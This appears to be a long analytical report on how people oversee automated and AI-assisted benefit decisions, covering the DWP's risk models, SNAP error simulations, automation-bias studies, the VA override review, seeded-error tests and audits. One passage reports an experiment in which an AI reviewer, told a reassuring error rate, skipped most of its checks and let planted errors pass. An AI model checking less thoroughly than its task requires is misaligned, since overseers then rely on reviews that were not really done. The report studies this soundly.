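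The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) claims to have a model about that good. Since 2022 it has scored requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, and sent the riskiest to a caseworker. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), the DWP found the model about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random control group. The DWP mixes the two groups and removes the scores, so caseworkers don't know why they received a request. This keeps the comparison fair and prevents a high score from prejudicing the caseworker, but it also gives caseworkers no hint of what to look for.

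The model refers people aged 45 and over and non-UK nationals more often than the fraud confirmed among them justifies. Honest claimants who are referred usually wait only a day longer for their money, but they have to find extra evidence. The DWP feeds review results back into the model. Without the control group, the department would learn very little about the people the model doesn't refer.

A much larger programme, Targeted Case Review, examines existing Universal Credit claims. By March 2025 it had reviewed 1,149,940 of them and found something wrong in 21%, including underpayments, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). About 906,000 reviews found nothing wrong. Claimants have two weeks to send evidence and may lose their payments if they miss the deadline. They then have a telephone interview. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson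 interviewed 22 claimants after a review for *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026), and they expect the programme to reach millions of people. The programme cost about £358 million over its first three years, or almost £1,500 for each incorrect claim it found.

So far the DWP has selected some of these claims at random and the rest with simple rules. In 2024–25, 20% of the reviewed claims were incorrect, compared with 24% in the random sample behind the official fraud and error statistics. The lower rate doesn't necessarily mean the targeting is worse than chance, because the random sample counts errors as small as 10p, while the programme looks for larger ones. Tech Monitor's *DWP’s fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias* reports that in 2023, when both figures were around 30%, the MP Jonathan Djanogly asked why the DWP was paying for a result it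 could get at random. An official replied that AI could do better.

The DWP is now testing a machine-learning model that helps select claims for these reviews, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The department says that its staff will make every decision on the selected cases and that some of the selection criteria have to stay secret. It also said in a written answer in October 2026 that it doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). But a reviewer who suspects fraud passes the claim to investigators, so selection by the model could be the first of two steps toward a fraud investigation.

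IBTimes UK gives no results from the trial. A fair test would mix the model's choices with random ones, as the DWP does for advances, and have the same staff review both to the same standard without knowing which is which. The random cases should stay even if the model does well, because they are meant to reveal new types of error. There is no particular reason to expect a model trained on old errors to give a new one a high score. The random sample has to be reasonably large. If the invented office picks 90 of its 900 cases at random, an error that affects one proposal in 100 has a 60% chance of appearing among them in a given month. For an error that affects one in 1,000, the chance is 9%.

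### Flags, scores and ordinary searches

A risk score can help a reviewer choose which case to open, but it doesn't show where in the case the mistake is. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated what would happen if a language model pointed to specific discrepancies instead. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the cost of SNAP, the US food-stamp programme, if their payment errors reach 6% of benefits. Marketplace reports that states are already spending millions of dollars on untested AI to find mistakes before payment.

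The simulation uses government audits of real cases from 2024, so the errors are known. In one version, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and reviewers search the riskiest for mistakes in areas such as earnings or housing costs. In another, AI compares the documents with what the caseworker entered, and reviewers check only what it flags. In the combined version, reviewers check the flags first, starting with the highest-risk cases, and then do ordinary searches of unflagged cases.

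| Assumption | Ordinary search | Check of an AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 minutes for each area of the case | 5 minutes for each flag |
| Chance of correcting an error that is there | 50% | 80% |
| Errors within reach | Any error in that area | Errors that show in the file, 80% of which get a flag |

Of the 27 jurisdictions (states plus the District of Columbia) that started at or above 6%, the combined version brought 26 below that threshold. Using risk scores alone brought 25 below it, but typically took about seven times as much reviewer time. Using AI flags alone brought 19 below it.

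The flags fell short because some errors leave no trace in the file. AI can compare a wage with a payslip, but it can't flag a job the applicant never mentioned. In Massachusetts, the reviewers had checked every flag while the state was still above 6%. This is why the combined version keeps the ordinary searches. In the simulation, though, a ten-minute search has an even chance of finding an unreported job, which seems generous unless the reviewer can consult other records.

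The sevenfold difference depends heavily on the values assumed in the table, which nobody has measured for a system like this. Risk scores alone would cost 2.8 times as much as the combined version if ordinary searches succeeded 80% of the time, and 4.2 times as much if checking a flag took ten minutes. The combined version was still cheaper in most jurisdictions under every assumption Chohlas-Wood tried.

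But he didn't vary the assumption that matters most here, that reviewers search just as carefully after AI has found nothing. Research on complacency suggests they won't. Once a case has a flag, nobody in the main simulation searches the rest of it, so a mistake in the wages can be missed because the flag was on the rent. In an alternative version, searching the unflagged areas as well brought all 27 jurisdictions below 6%, usually at a higher cost. The audits cover only households that received benefits, so the simulation can't show whether any of this would help people whom a state wrongly refused.

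### What the reviewer sees first

A reviewer who sees a proposal before the evidence starts from someone else's answer. One remedy is to have reviewers give their own answer before they see the proposal. The experts who scored teaching videos did this, and they seldom moved their scores towards errors planted in an AI's output.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two similar designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals by replacing an ingredient, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to get it. These groups followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard. But participants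 gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an office that chose a design by staff preference could easily pick a less effective one.

Deciding before seeing the AI's proposal can also make reviewers too stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. This matters when 99% of proposals are right, because the added disagreement would mostly be with correct proposals.

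The bigger problem is time. If it takes 45 minutes to decide a case from scratch, deciding all 9,000 before looking at the proposals takes 6,750 hours a month, and the system saves hardly any work. A quicker version is to have reviewers answer one question about the evidence before they see the proposal. For burial claims, it could be "Does any document show a transport cost?" At 20 seconds a case, this takes 50 hours a month, so if an escaped error takes up 30 hours, the question saves time overall if it catches two more errors a month. The answer has to come from the documents, and the question should change from time to time, or reviewers will learn to click "no". A general reminder is unlikely to have the same effect, since the word "Verify" made no difference in Skitka's experiment.

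The evidence that explanations help reviewers catch an AI's errors is poor. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help with judging the sentiment of product reviews and answering questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the people, and its help improved their results. Adding explanations didn't improve the results further, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

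Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern across 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. Few of the experiments closely resembled casework, so these averages are only a rough guide.

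Explanations can help when they make the answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. A person who can see at a glance that the AI's path runs through a wall can reject it without solving the maze. The assistant that helped law students check debt judgments similarly linked each recommendation to a page in the file.

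Links only lead to evidence the system used, so they wouldn't reveal the overlooked receipt in the burial claim. The screen should also list the documents and pages the system didn't use for the proposal. Seeing a funeral receipt on that list would give the reviewer a reason to open it. This suggestion is untested, and in a long file the list may be too long to be useful.

A second reviewer is the most expensive addition. Two reviewers who each catch 40% of errors will together catch 64% if their misses are independent, but still only 40% if they miss the same errors. Real pairs fall in between, and probably do worse when the second reviewer can see that the first approved the case. The pairs in Skitka's experiment did no better than people working alone.

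Breast screening shows how an office might decide which cases need a second reader. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Hernström et al., 2025) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this routine or to one in which an AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read the images. The AI routine needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the higher detection rate may have come from the marks as much as from the allocation of readers. Radiologists also know what a tumour looks like, but an unexpected exception in a benefit claim may not resemble anything its readers have seen.

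### How much time to allow

Earlier calculations for the hypothetical office allowed 10 or 15 minutes for a proper check. Suppose its reviewers actually spend two minutes on each check and catch 40 of the 100 wrong proposals. Their manager considers giving them 10 minutes, which she assumes would let them catch 80.

| | Two minutes | Ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of checking a month | 300 | 1,500 |
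| Errors that escape | 60 | 20 |
| Total if an escaped error costs 10 hours | 900 | 1,700 |
| Total if an escaped error costs 30 hours | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Total if an escaped error costs 50 hours | 3,300 | 2,500 |

The longer check costs 1,200 more hours, the work of about eight full-time staff, and stops 40 more errors:

$$\frac{1{,}500-300}{80-40} = 30 \text{ hours per error.}$$

The review saves time overall only if an escaped error would take up more than about 30 staff hours. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this kind of figure the break-even defect cost and computes it for an earlier experiment with management consultants. On a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 was bad at it, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time.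 The AI saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right.

But staff hours are a bad measure of harm. If a claimant doesn't notice that her payment is too low, nobody spends any time on the error, so it counts as harmless. An office that relied on this measure would hardly check at all. Staff hours also leave out the weeks a family goes without money, the debt it takes on and the home it may lose. An office has to put a value on these harms before it uses the formula. It may find this distasteful, but giving reviewers two minutes already puts an unstated value on them.

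The table compares only two options. Lijo's model of checking, borrowed from the theory of searching for lost objects, covers the times in between. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within $V$ minutes is

$$s(V)=1-e^{-V/\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find one. Each extra minute therefore finds less than the one before. If $q$ is the share of drafts that are wrong, $c$ the cost of an escaped error in minutes and $R$ the cost of repairing one that the reviewer catches, the best checking time is

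$$V^*=\kappa\,\ln\frac{q\,(c-R)}{\kappa},$$

or zero if this is negative.

A reviewer who catches 40% of errors in two minutes has a $\kappa$ of about 3.9 minutes. If an escaped error wastes 30 hours and repairs take hardly any time, the best check lasts about 6.4 minutes and catches 80% of errors. So on this model the manager should reject both of her options. Ten minutes would catch 92%, more than she assumed. Her assumption may be more realistic, because the formula implies that anyone who looks long enough will find the error. Many of the programmers who checked a coding agent's work missed defects because they were checking the wrong thing, and extra time doesn't help much with that.

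Oddly, the model predicts that halving the system's error rate would save review time without sparing any claimants a wrong decision. Reviewers who know about the improvement should spend 2.7 minutes less on each proposal, so about 20 errors a month would still escape. Making errors easier to find would reduce that number. If links to the evidence halved the time it takes to find an error, the best checking time would fall to about 4.5 minutes and only about ten errors a month would escape. Nobody has tested this prediction on people.

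Reviewers who estimate the error rate from the errors they catch would trust the system too much. They would put the rate at one in 225 instead of one in 90 and, by the formula, check for 2.8 minutes instead of 6.4. Each month, the office would save about 540 hours of checking but lose about 880 hours to the 29 additional errors it let through. A manager who tracks time per case would see only the saving.

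Lijo tested how over-trust affects an AI reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a planted wrong figure, and it could look up each of a brief's nine figures in company filings. When its instructions gave the true error rate, it caught every wrong figure. When the instructions gave a rate of 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs passed review with an error. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing. The experiment covers one model and doesn't show what people would do, but an office that uses AI as a second reader should be careful about including a reassuring track record in the AI's instructions.

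An office may eventually want to stop checking some kinds of claims. On Lijo's model, checking isn't worthwhile if the error rate is below $\kappa/(c-R)$, which here is about 0.22%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the office would have to check about 1,400 proposals for that kind of claim thoroughly and find no errors. It would have to repeat this whenever the law or the software changed.

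Scheduling time for review doesn't help if reviewers have reasons not to use it. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, says in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* that people with an incentive to rush will probably defer to the AI. Patrick Hall of George Washington University says companies may advertise that an agent prepares loan documents in three minutes without mentioning the 11 hours somebody spends verifying them. An office can also give reviewers a block of time with no phone calls or urgent cases. This adds no direct costs, but other staff have to answer the phone during that time.

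### Keeping people able to decide unaided

Reviewers can have plenty of time and still miss an error because they no longer know how to decide the case. The best-known recent evidence that this can happen comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The doctors used the AI for only some examinations, and the study looked at the ones done without it.

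Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study doesn't prove that AI made the doctors worse, because the researchers didn't randomly assign them to work with or without it. Something else may have changed at the same time. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, for example, and busier doctors may find less. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. And even if AI caused the drop, three months is too short to tell whether the doctors lost skill or just got used to its help, in which case a few weeks without it might bring the rate back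 up.

Caseworkers don't search moving images, so a study of airline pilots may be more relevant to them. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hands-on flying was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking, such as keeping track of where they were without the navigation display or recognising that an instrument had failed, and casework is nearly all thinking.

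In the invented office, caseworkers spend 750 hours a month deciding the 1,000 cases that the system hands over, while reviewers only check proposals. If they all took turns at both jobs, everyone would stay in practice at deciding cases from scratch, and the total workload would be about the same. Of those 1,000 cases, 800 are ordinary and suit people who are still learning. The other 200 need the most experienced staff, so a strict rota would sometimes give an unusual case to someone who isn't ready for it. Pairing that person with an experienced colleague would help, but it would take some of the colleague's time.

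An office with few handovers can set aside some ordinary cases for reviewers to decide manually, without seeing the system's proposals. If ten reviewers each decide ten of these cases a month, at 45 minutes per case, the work takes 75 hours, or 5% of the time that ten-minute checks would require. The cases should come from the whole range of the office's work, because practice on simple claims won't keep up the knowledge needed for complicated ones. Only about one of the 100 cases will have a wrong proposal, so the office should treat the time as training and not expect it to catch many errors.

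Short returns to manual work may also restore attention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), using a flight simulation in which automation usually monitored the engine gauges. After monitoring the gauges themselves for ten minutes, participants detected more of the automation's failures when it took over again. An office could copy this by having reviewers decide the first case of each session without an AI proposal. It is uncertain whether this would work in an office, because the experiment measured the effect over minutes, while a reviewer may do the job for years.

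There is less evidence for rotating reviews among teams, bringing in outside experts or appointing a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for mistakes, all of which the consultant Leigh Coney recommends in American Banker. New reviewers may notice what the regular ones have stopped seeing, but they know less about the work. In the coding study, beginners fixed far fewer silent defects than advanced programmers did. If an office rotates its reviewers too quickly, they could become suspicious of every proposal without being able to tell which ones are wrong.

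## Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

An office that changes its review process will want to know whether reviewers now catch more errors. The EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the EU institutions, defines effective human oversight as involvement with a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". *READY or Not*, a framework for deciding whether an AI agent is reliable enough to use, likewise treats the success rate of human review as something to measure or state openly as an assumption. Most offices already have figures such as how often reviewers approve a proposal and how long they take, but these are poor substitutes for that success rate.

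### Approval rates, override rates and review times

In the invented office, reviewers send back 218 of 9,000 proposals a month, so the manager sees that they approved 97.6% and overrode 2.4%. Very different reviewers could produce the same figures:

| Reviewers who send back 218 proposals | Errors caught | Right proposals sent back | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose them at random | 2 | 216 | 98 |
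| Work like those in the invented office | 40 | 178 | 60 |
| Catch every error but query too much | 100 | 118 | 0 |

The override rate is most informative when it is zero. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and test software, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing it. Reaching that conclusion takes enough cases, because at 30 proposals a day, even a perfect reviewer has a 72% chance of finding nothing to override on a given day and about a 4% chance over ten days.

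If the override rate rises, the software may have got worse, reviewers may have become more careful, or they may be querying more correct proposals. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends looking at individual cases as well.

A very short review time can show that nobody read the file, but a reviewer can spend a long time on a file without checking the right thing. When Lijo let his AI reviewer look up only three of the nine figures in each brief, it caught 48% of the planted errors. With nine look-ups, it caught all of them. An activity log would show some checking in both cases.

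### When staff overruled the veterans' claims system

Overrides can also be mistakes. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays disability compensation to almost six million people. Its staff decide claims in a system that calculates parts of the decision and warns about possible errors. Staff can override the calculations and the warnings, and sometimes they should, because the system doesn't always match the evidence or current policy. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA’s Process for System Overrides* (2026) examined whether staff were right to override the system.

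The system recorded 56,120 overrides between April and September 2024. The inspectors divided them into five types and drew a random sample of 298. They excluded 54 that they couldn't confirm from the final decision. The remaining 244 represented about 50,800 overrides.

| What staff overrode | Estimated overrides | Overrides examined | Not warranted | Warranted but badly justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
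| Warning against another medical examination | 660 | 137 | 85 | 9 |
| Warning against counting the same symptoms twice | 25,900 | 61 | 11 | 11 |
| Prompt to consider extra money for a housebound veteran | 11,400 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Calculated disability rating | 12,600 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Calculated start date | 160 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The inspectors sampled the examination warnings far more heavily than the rest, so they weighted the results. In the sample, 48% of overrides were unwarranted or badly justified, but the weighted estimate for all overrides is 19%. The inspectors found these problems only in the first two types, where they affected an estimated 9,900 of 26,600 overrides, or 37%. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 27% to 47%, because most of the 9,900 comes from 22 sampled overrides of the warning about symptoms, each representing about 425 others.

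About 5,200 of the 9,900 overrides were not warranted. In one case, a veteran was due a 100% disability rating for six months and 10% after that. The system warned against another examination, but a claims processor overrode the warning, scheduled one and kept the rating at 100%. VA overpaid about $16,000 and spent about $490 on the unnecessary examination. In another case, a processor counted the same foot pain under two diagnoses, which led to an overpayment of about $3,700. Twelve overrides in the sample had already cost VA about $67,200 between them. (This is the actual cost of those 12, and not an estimate for the whole programme.)

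In the other 4,700 cases, staff were right to override but didn't give a valid reason. VA had never published guidance on what a valid reason was, so the inspectors asked the department for a definition and used that.

The inspectors concluded that the 24,100 overrides of the other three types were all warranted, but their sample was too small to establish this. Even if 26% of the housebound overrides were wrong, a sample of ten would contain no errors about one time in 20. If almost 12% of the calculated rating overrides were wrong, a sample of 24 would contain no errors equally often. VA's own evaluation in fiscal year 2025, which focused on overrides of calculated ratings, found that only about 64% of the overrides it reviewed were accurate. The inspectors found all 24 in their sample warranted. Chance can't plausibly explain this difference, so the two reviews probably used different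 selections of cases or different standards.

VA used to check overrides routinely. In January 2018 it assigned this duty to the quality teams in its regional offices. But it had trouble producing usable lists of overrides, and the overrides it looked at were mostly correct. It dropped the procedure in February 2019 and removed the duty in July 2020. When the inspectors visited four offices, three still had overrides from as far back as 2017 waiting for review, and one of the four had more than 15,000 in its queue. Some staff believed their overrides were accurate because nobody had told them otherwise.

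VA agreed with the findings and all five recommendations. It planned to publish guidance on valid reasons by 31 July 2026, and to restart quality reviews with individual feedback by the end of the year. A new dashboard, due at the same time, will replace the old one, which also counted overrides that staff had reversed before finishing the claim. The inspectors had not tested the new dashboard when they published their review. By 31 January 2027, VA aimed to improve or remove the screen that holds the unreviewed overrides, and by 31 March 2027, to develop and implement a plan for monitoring whether the reviews work.

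People can be wrong when they overrule a system as well as when they follow it. Most overrides of the examination warning were mistakes, so a manager who took them as a sign of careful checking would have been misled. The review covered only overrides, so it can't show how often staff accepted a wrong warning or calculation. ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's guidance on auditing AI, asks organisations to log every override and the reason for it. VA already had such a log, but it was of little use while nobody checked the entries.

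### Seeded errors

A log alone is not enough to measure how many errors reviewers catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of testing oversight under the EU AI Act. A checklist takes few resources, but it can confirm that reviewers have had training without showing that they detect errors. An experiment can show whether they do, but it takes time and expertise.

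A fairly simple way to measure how many errors reviewers catch is to place known errors among their real cases. Airports have done this for decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes a US plan to show baggage screeners fictional images of guns and other threats throughout their shifts and record their responses.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of such tests at a European airport. The software added a fictional threat to 2.9% of the X-ray images of cabin bags. When a screener pressed the button for a suspicious item, the system immediately showed whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener had to examine the image again without it, in case the bag also contained a real threat. If the item was not fictional, staff inspected the bag.

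The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items through security, and screeners found 79% of the items. The odds of finding a real item were almost 50% higher for a screener who scored one standard deviation higher on the fictional threats. But screeners did better on the fictional threats than on the real items, so a screener who scores 90% on them won't necessarily find 90% of real threats. Some of the fictional images look artificial, which Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn could undermine the method. Scores also rose over the four years, perhaps partly because screeners had learned to recognise the images.

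A benefits office could run its own version like this:

1. Collect real errors from closed cases and copy each one into an invented claim, with a new name and reference number and an address that belongs to the office.
2. Mark the claim as a test in a field that reviewers can't see. The software that sends payments, letters and data to other agencies must block anything with this mark, whatever the reviewer decides.
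3. Try the block first by approving one test claim and sending back another, then confirm that nothing has left the office.
4. Mix the test claims into ordinary work at irregular intervals. Tell reviewers that some claims are tests, but not which ones.
5. Give the reviewer the result after each decision. Then remove the claim from the queues, from the office's statistics and from any data it uses to train models.

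The office could instead alter the proposal on a real claim, much as airports do with real bags. This would be more realistic, but a family might lose its payment if the block failed. With an invented claimant, the worst likely result of a failure is a letter to the office's own address.

If reviewers catch about 40% of errors, the number of seeded errors needed to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, is

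$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6}{0.1^2} \approx 93.$$

At two minutes each, reviewing 93 claims takes about three hours, so most of the effort goes into preparing them. Using them all in one month would raise the prevalence of errors from 1.1% to 2.1%. People catch more errors when errors are more common, so the measured catch rate could be too high. Spreading the claims over six months keeps prevalence at about 1.3%, but the office then has to wait half a year for the result.

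Ninety-three errors are enough to assess a team but not to rank its members. If ten reviewers each see about nine of them, the margin of error for each person is more than 30 percentage points either way. Buser and colleagues found that they needed about 100 fictional threats per screener to rank screeners roughly, provided the images were hard enough. They needed an average of 214 to reach the reliability they recommend when a poor score has consequences for the screener.

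The catch rate also depends on which errors the office seeds. Programmers who checked a coding agent's work fixed 75% of the silent defects in one task and 8% in another. An office that seeded equal numbers of these two kinds of error would measure a catch rate of about 42%. If nine in ten were the easier kind, it would measure 68% with the same reviewers. The office also can't seed types of error that nobody has thought of, so the measured rate leaves them out.

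*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends measuring how many seeded faults people catch without the machine's help. An office could show reviewers some test claims without the system's proposal. If they catch many more of the errors that way, they know enough to do the job, and seeing the proposal is probably causing them to miss errors.

### Deciding a random sample again

Blind re-decision can find errors that nobody thought to seed. The office picks cases at random from everything that reached a reviewer, including cases the reviewer sent back. An experienced caseworker then decides each case from the documents, without seeing the system's proposal or the first reviewer's decision, and the office compares the results. The comparison also reveals correct proposals that a reviewer overrode. The VA inspectors checked overrides in a similar way, but they knew what the staff had decided.

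At 45 minutes a case, deciding 200 cases again takes 150 hours and turns up about two wrong proposals. Finding 93 wrong proposals would take about 8,400 cases and 6,300 hours, so the office can't use this method alone to measure its catch rate with any precision.

The second caseworker also makes mistakes. If they get 5% of cases wrong, they will disagree with about ten right answers in a sample of 200, compared with about two wrong proposals. This worry is realistic, since law students who checked debt judgments without AI got the date of the last payment right only 78% of the time. Someone else therefore has to settle each disagreement, preferably without knowing who gave which answer. In some cases both answers will be reasonable, so the office is inconsistent but neither person necessarily made an error.

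If two people read the same file and misunderstand a rule in the same way, they will agree on the wrong answer. This would have happened with the UK's carer's allowance claims, because the official guidance was flawed. A second reading also cannot reveal a job that the claimant never reported.

### Auditing decisions that have gone out

In an audit, the auditor takes a random sample of released decisions and checks each one thoroughly. The auditor sees the decision but can also consult other records or contact the claimant. For example, VA OIG audited automated survivors' claims after release.

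The invented office releases 8,782 decisions a month on the system's proposal, and 60 of them, or 0.68%, are wrong. The chance that a random sample of 200 contains no errors is

$$(1-0.0068)^{200} \approx 0.25,$$

so the audit will find nothing in about one month in four, even though 60 people receive a wrong decision every month. A clean sample of 200 rules out only error rates above about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. That is no help in deciding whether review works, because the error rate would be only 1.1% if reviewers approved everything unread. They would even get a clean audit in about one month in nine.

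The results become more useful as they add up. Over a year, the office would audit 2,400 decisions and find about 16 errors, which puts the error rate between roughly 0.4% and 1.1%. That corresponds to between 33 and 95 escaped errors a month. If the office also knows that reviewers catch 40 a month, because caseworkers confirm which of the returned proposals were wrong, it can estimate the catch rate for real errors:

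$$\frac{40}{40+95} \approx 30\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{40}{40+33} \approx 55\%.$$

This range is wider than the one from 93 seeded errors, and the audits take about 1,800 hours a year at 45 minutes each. But the audit estimate includes errors that nobody expected, as long as the auditor can recognise them. If it is clearly lower than the rate for seeded errors, the seeded errors are probably too easy to catch, like the fictional threats at the airport.

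To make this calculation, the office has to record when somebody finds each error. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a similar record for AI companies, showing whether each defect was found during review, after review or after release, and how serious it was. The office can also audit rare or high-stakes claims more heavily, as long as it weights the results as the VA inspectors did.

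An audit finds an error only after the decision has gone out, when the claimant may already have lost money. Auditors are also prone to automation bias, because they see the decision before they check it. The office can guard against this by having auditors decide some cases without seeing the original decision.

### Separating skill from caution

Reviewers can raise their catch rate simply by querying more proposals. Signal detection theory, from psychology, separates the ability to recognise errors from the readiness to query. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this theory to people who oversee AI. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement rates can hide a change in how much evidence people require before they decide.

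In casework, the signal is an error in the proposal. The theory assumes that every proposal looks suspicious to some degree, that wrong ones look more suspicious on average, and that the reviewer queries anything above a certain level. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for right and wrong proposals. If $H$ is the catch rate and $F$ is the share of right proposals that reviewers query (the false-alarm rate), then

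$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)],$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into standard deviations on the normal curve. The sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the average right and the average wrong proposal, and is zero if reviewers can't tell them apart. The criterion, $c$, is above zero if reviewers lean towards approval and below zero if they lean towards querying.

The invented office's reviewers catch 40% of errors and query 2% of correct proposals. Since $z(0.40)=-0.25$ and $z(0.02)=-2.05$, their sensitivity is about 1.8 and their criterion is about 1.15, which means they lean strongly towards approval. If they had the same sensitivity but leaned neither way, they would catch 82% of errors but also query 18% of correct proposals, about 1,640 a month.

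A tendency to approve can therefore be sensible when most proposals are right. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise finds, in a mathematical model, that a tendency to accept AI advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person. The question for the office is whether its reviewers approve too readily.

With a sensitivity of 1.8 and a criterion of 1.15, reviewers query a proposal when what they see is at least $e^{d'c} \approx 8$ times as likely in a wrong proposal as in a right one. If a missed error did no more harm than a needless query, the best threshold would again be 89 times. That is about 11 times the reviewers' threshold, so by this rough estimate they are acting as if a missed error were about 11 times as bad as a needless query.

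Suppose a needless query takes 45 minutes and a missed error wastes 30 hours, which is 40 times as much. The best threshold is then about 2.2. Reviewers with the same sensitivity would catch 68% of errors and query 9% of right proposals. They would stop about 28 more errors a month at the price of about 620 more needless queries, or 17 hours of work per error. Asking reviewers to query more readily would be worthwhile here, but giving them better evidence could produce the same catch rate without the extra queries:

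| Reviewers | Errors queried | Right proposals queried | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented office now | 40% | 2% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Same reviewers, querying more readily | 68% | 9% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Same reviewers with better evidence | 68% | 2% | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Experts who rated teaching videos | 44% | 10% | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The last row uses the results of the experts who disagreed with an AI's ratings. They caught a slightly larger share of errors than the invented office's reviewers, but they queried more and were worse at telling correct outputs from errors. The tasks differ too much to show which group was more skilled, but the comparison shows why a catch rate should be reported with a false-alarm rate.

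These measures are imprecise when the sample of errors is small. With 93 seeded errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, so the sensitivity could be from about 1.5 to 2.1. An average can also hide a kind of error that reviewers usually miss. If reviewers query 2% of correct proposals and catch 75% of one kind of error but only 8% of another, their sensitivity is 2.7 for the first kind and 0.6 for the second.

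## Finding and correcting errors that passed every check

An error that reviewers miss leaves the office as a finished decision and usually comes to light only if somebody outside objects. The invented office releases 60 wrong decisions a month. If half are refusals and people appeal a fifth of those, only six of the 60 errors come to light.

The six are also unrepresentative of the rest. People who receive too much money rarely complain, and many don't know they were overpaid. People who receive too little notice only if they know the right amount, and nobody notices when a letter leaves out a finding. A manager who learned about errors only from appeals would conclude that the system was too strict, even if it was too generous just as often.

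Wrong refusals can stay hidden too. If a faulty rule refuses five eligible people a month and each has a one-in-five chance of appealing, there is a 33% chance that nobody appeals that month. When somebody does appeal, the caseworker may correct that case without checking who else the rule has refused. So the office should record the cause of every successful appeal and search for other cases with the same cause.

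GAO's *Medicaid Eligibility* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes system errors in Medicaid, the public health coverage for people on low incomes. In Texas, about 100,000 eligible people lost coverage through such errors, some because the system never processed the forms they had returned. The federal government learned of this from outside groups. In California, a defect kept about 175,000 people enrolled who should have lost coverage. GAO doesn't credit any outside group with finding the California defect, and the people affected had no reason to report it.

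Sometimes only an inspector finds the error. VA OIG estimated that about 2,000 of the automated US burial claims described earlier were underpaid by a total of $1.9 million, or roughly $950 each. Families whose letters left out the decision on transport had no stated decision to appeal.

### Survivors' claims that software grants alone

VA also pays a monthly benefit to survivors of veterans who died from a service-related injury or illness. As with burial claims, software can decide one of these claims, pay it and send the letter without human involvement. If its rules don't allow a grant, the claim goes to staff in Philadelphia. Because the software never denies a claim, few of the people whose claims it decides have a reason to object.

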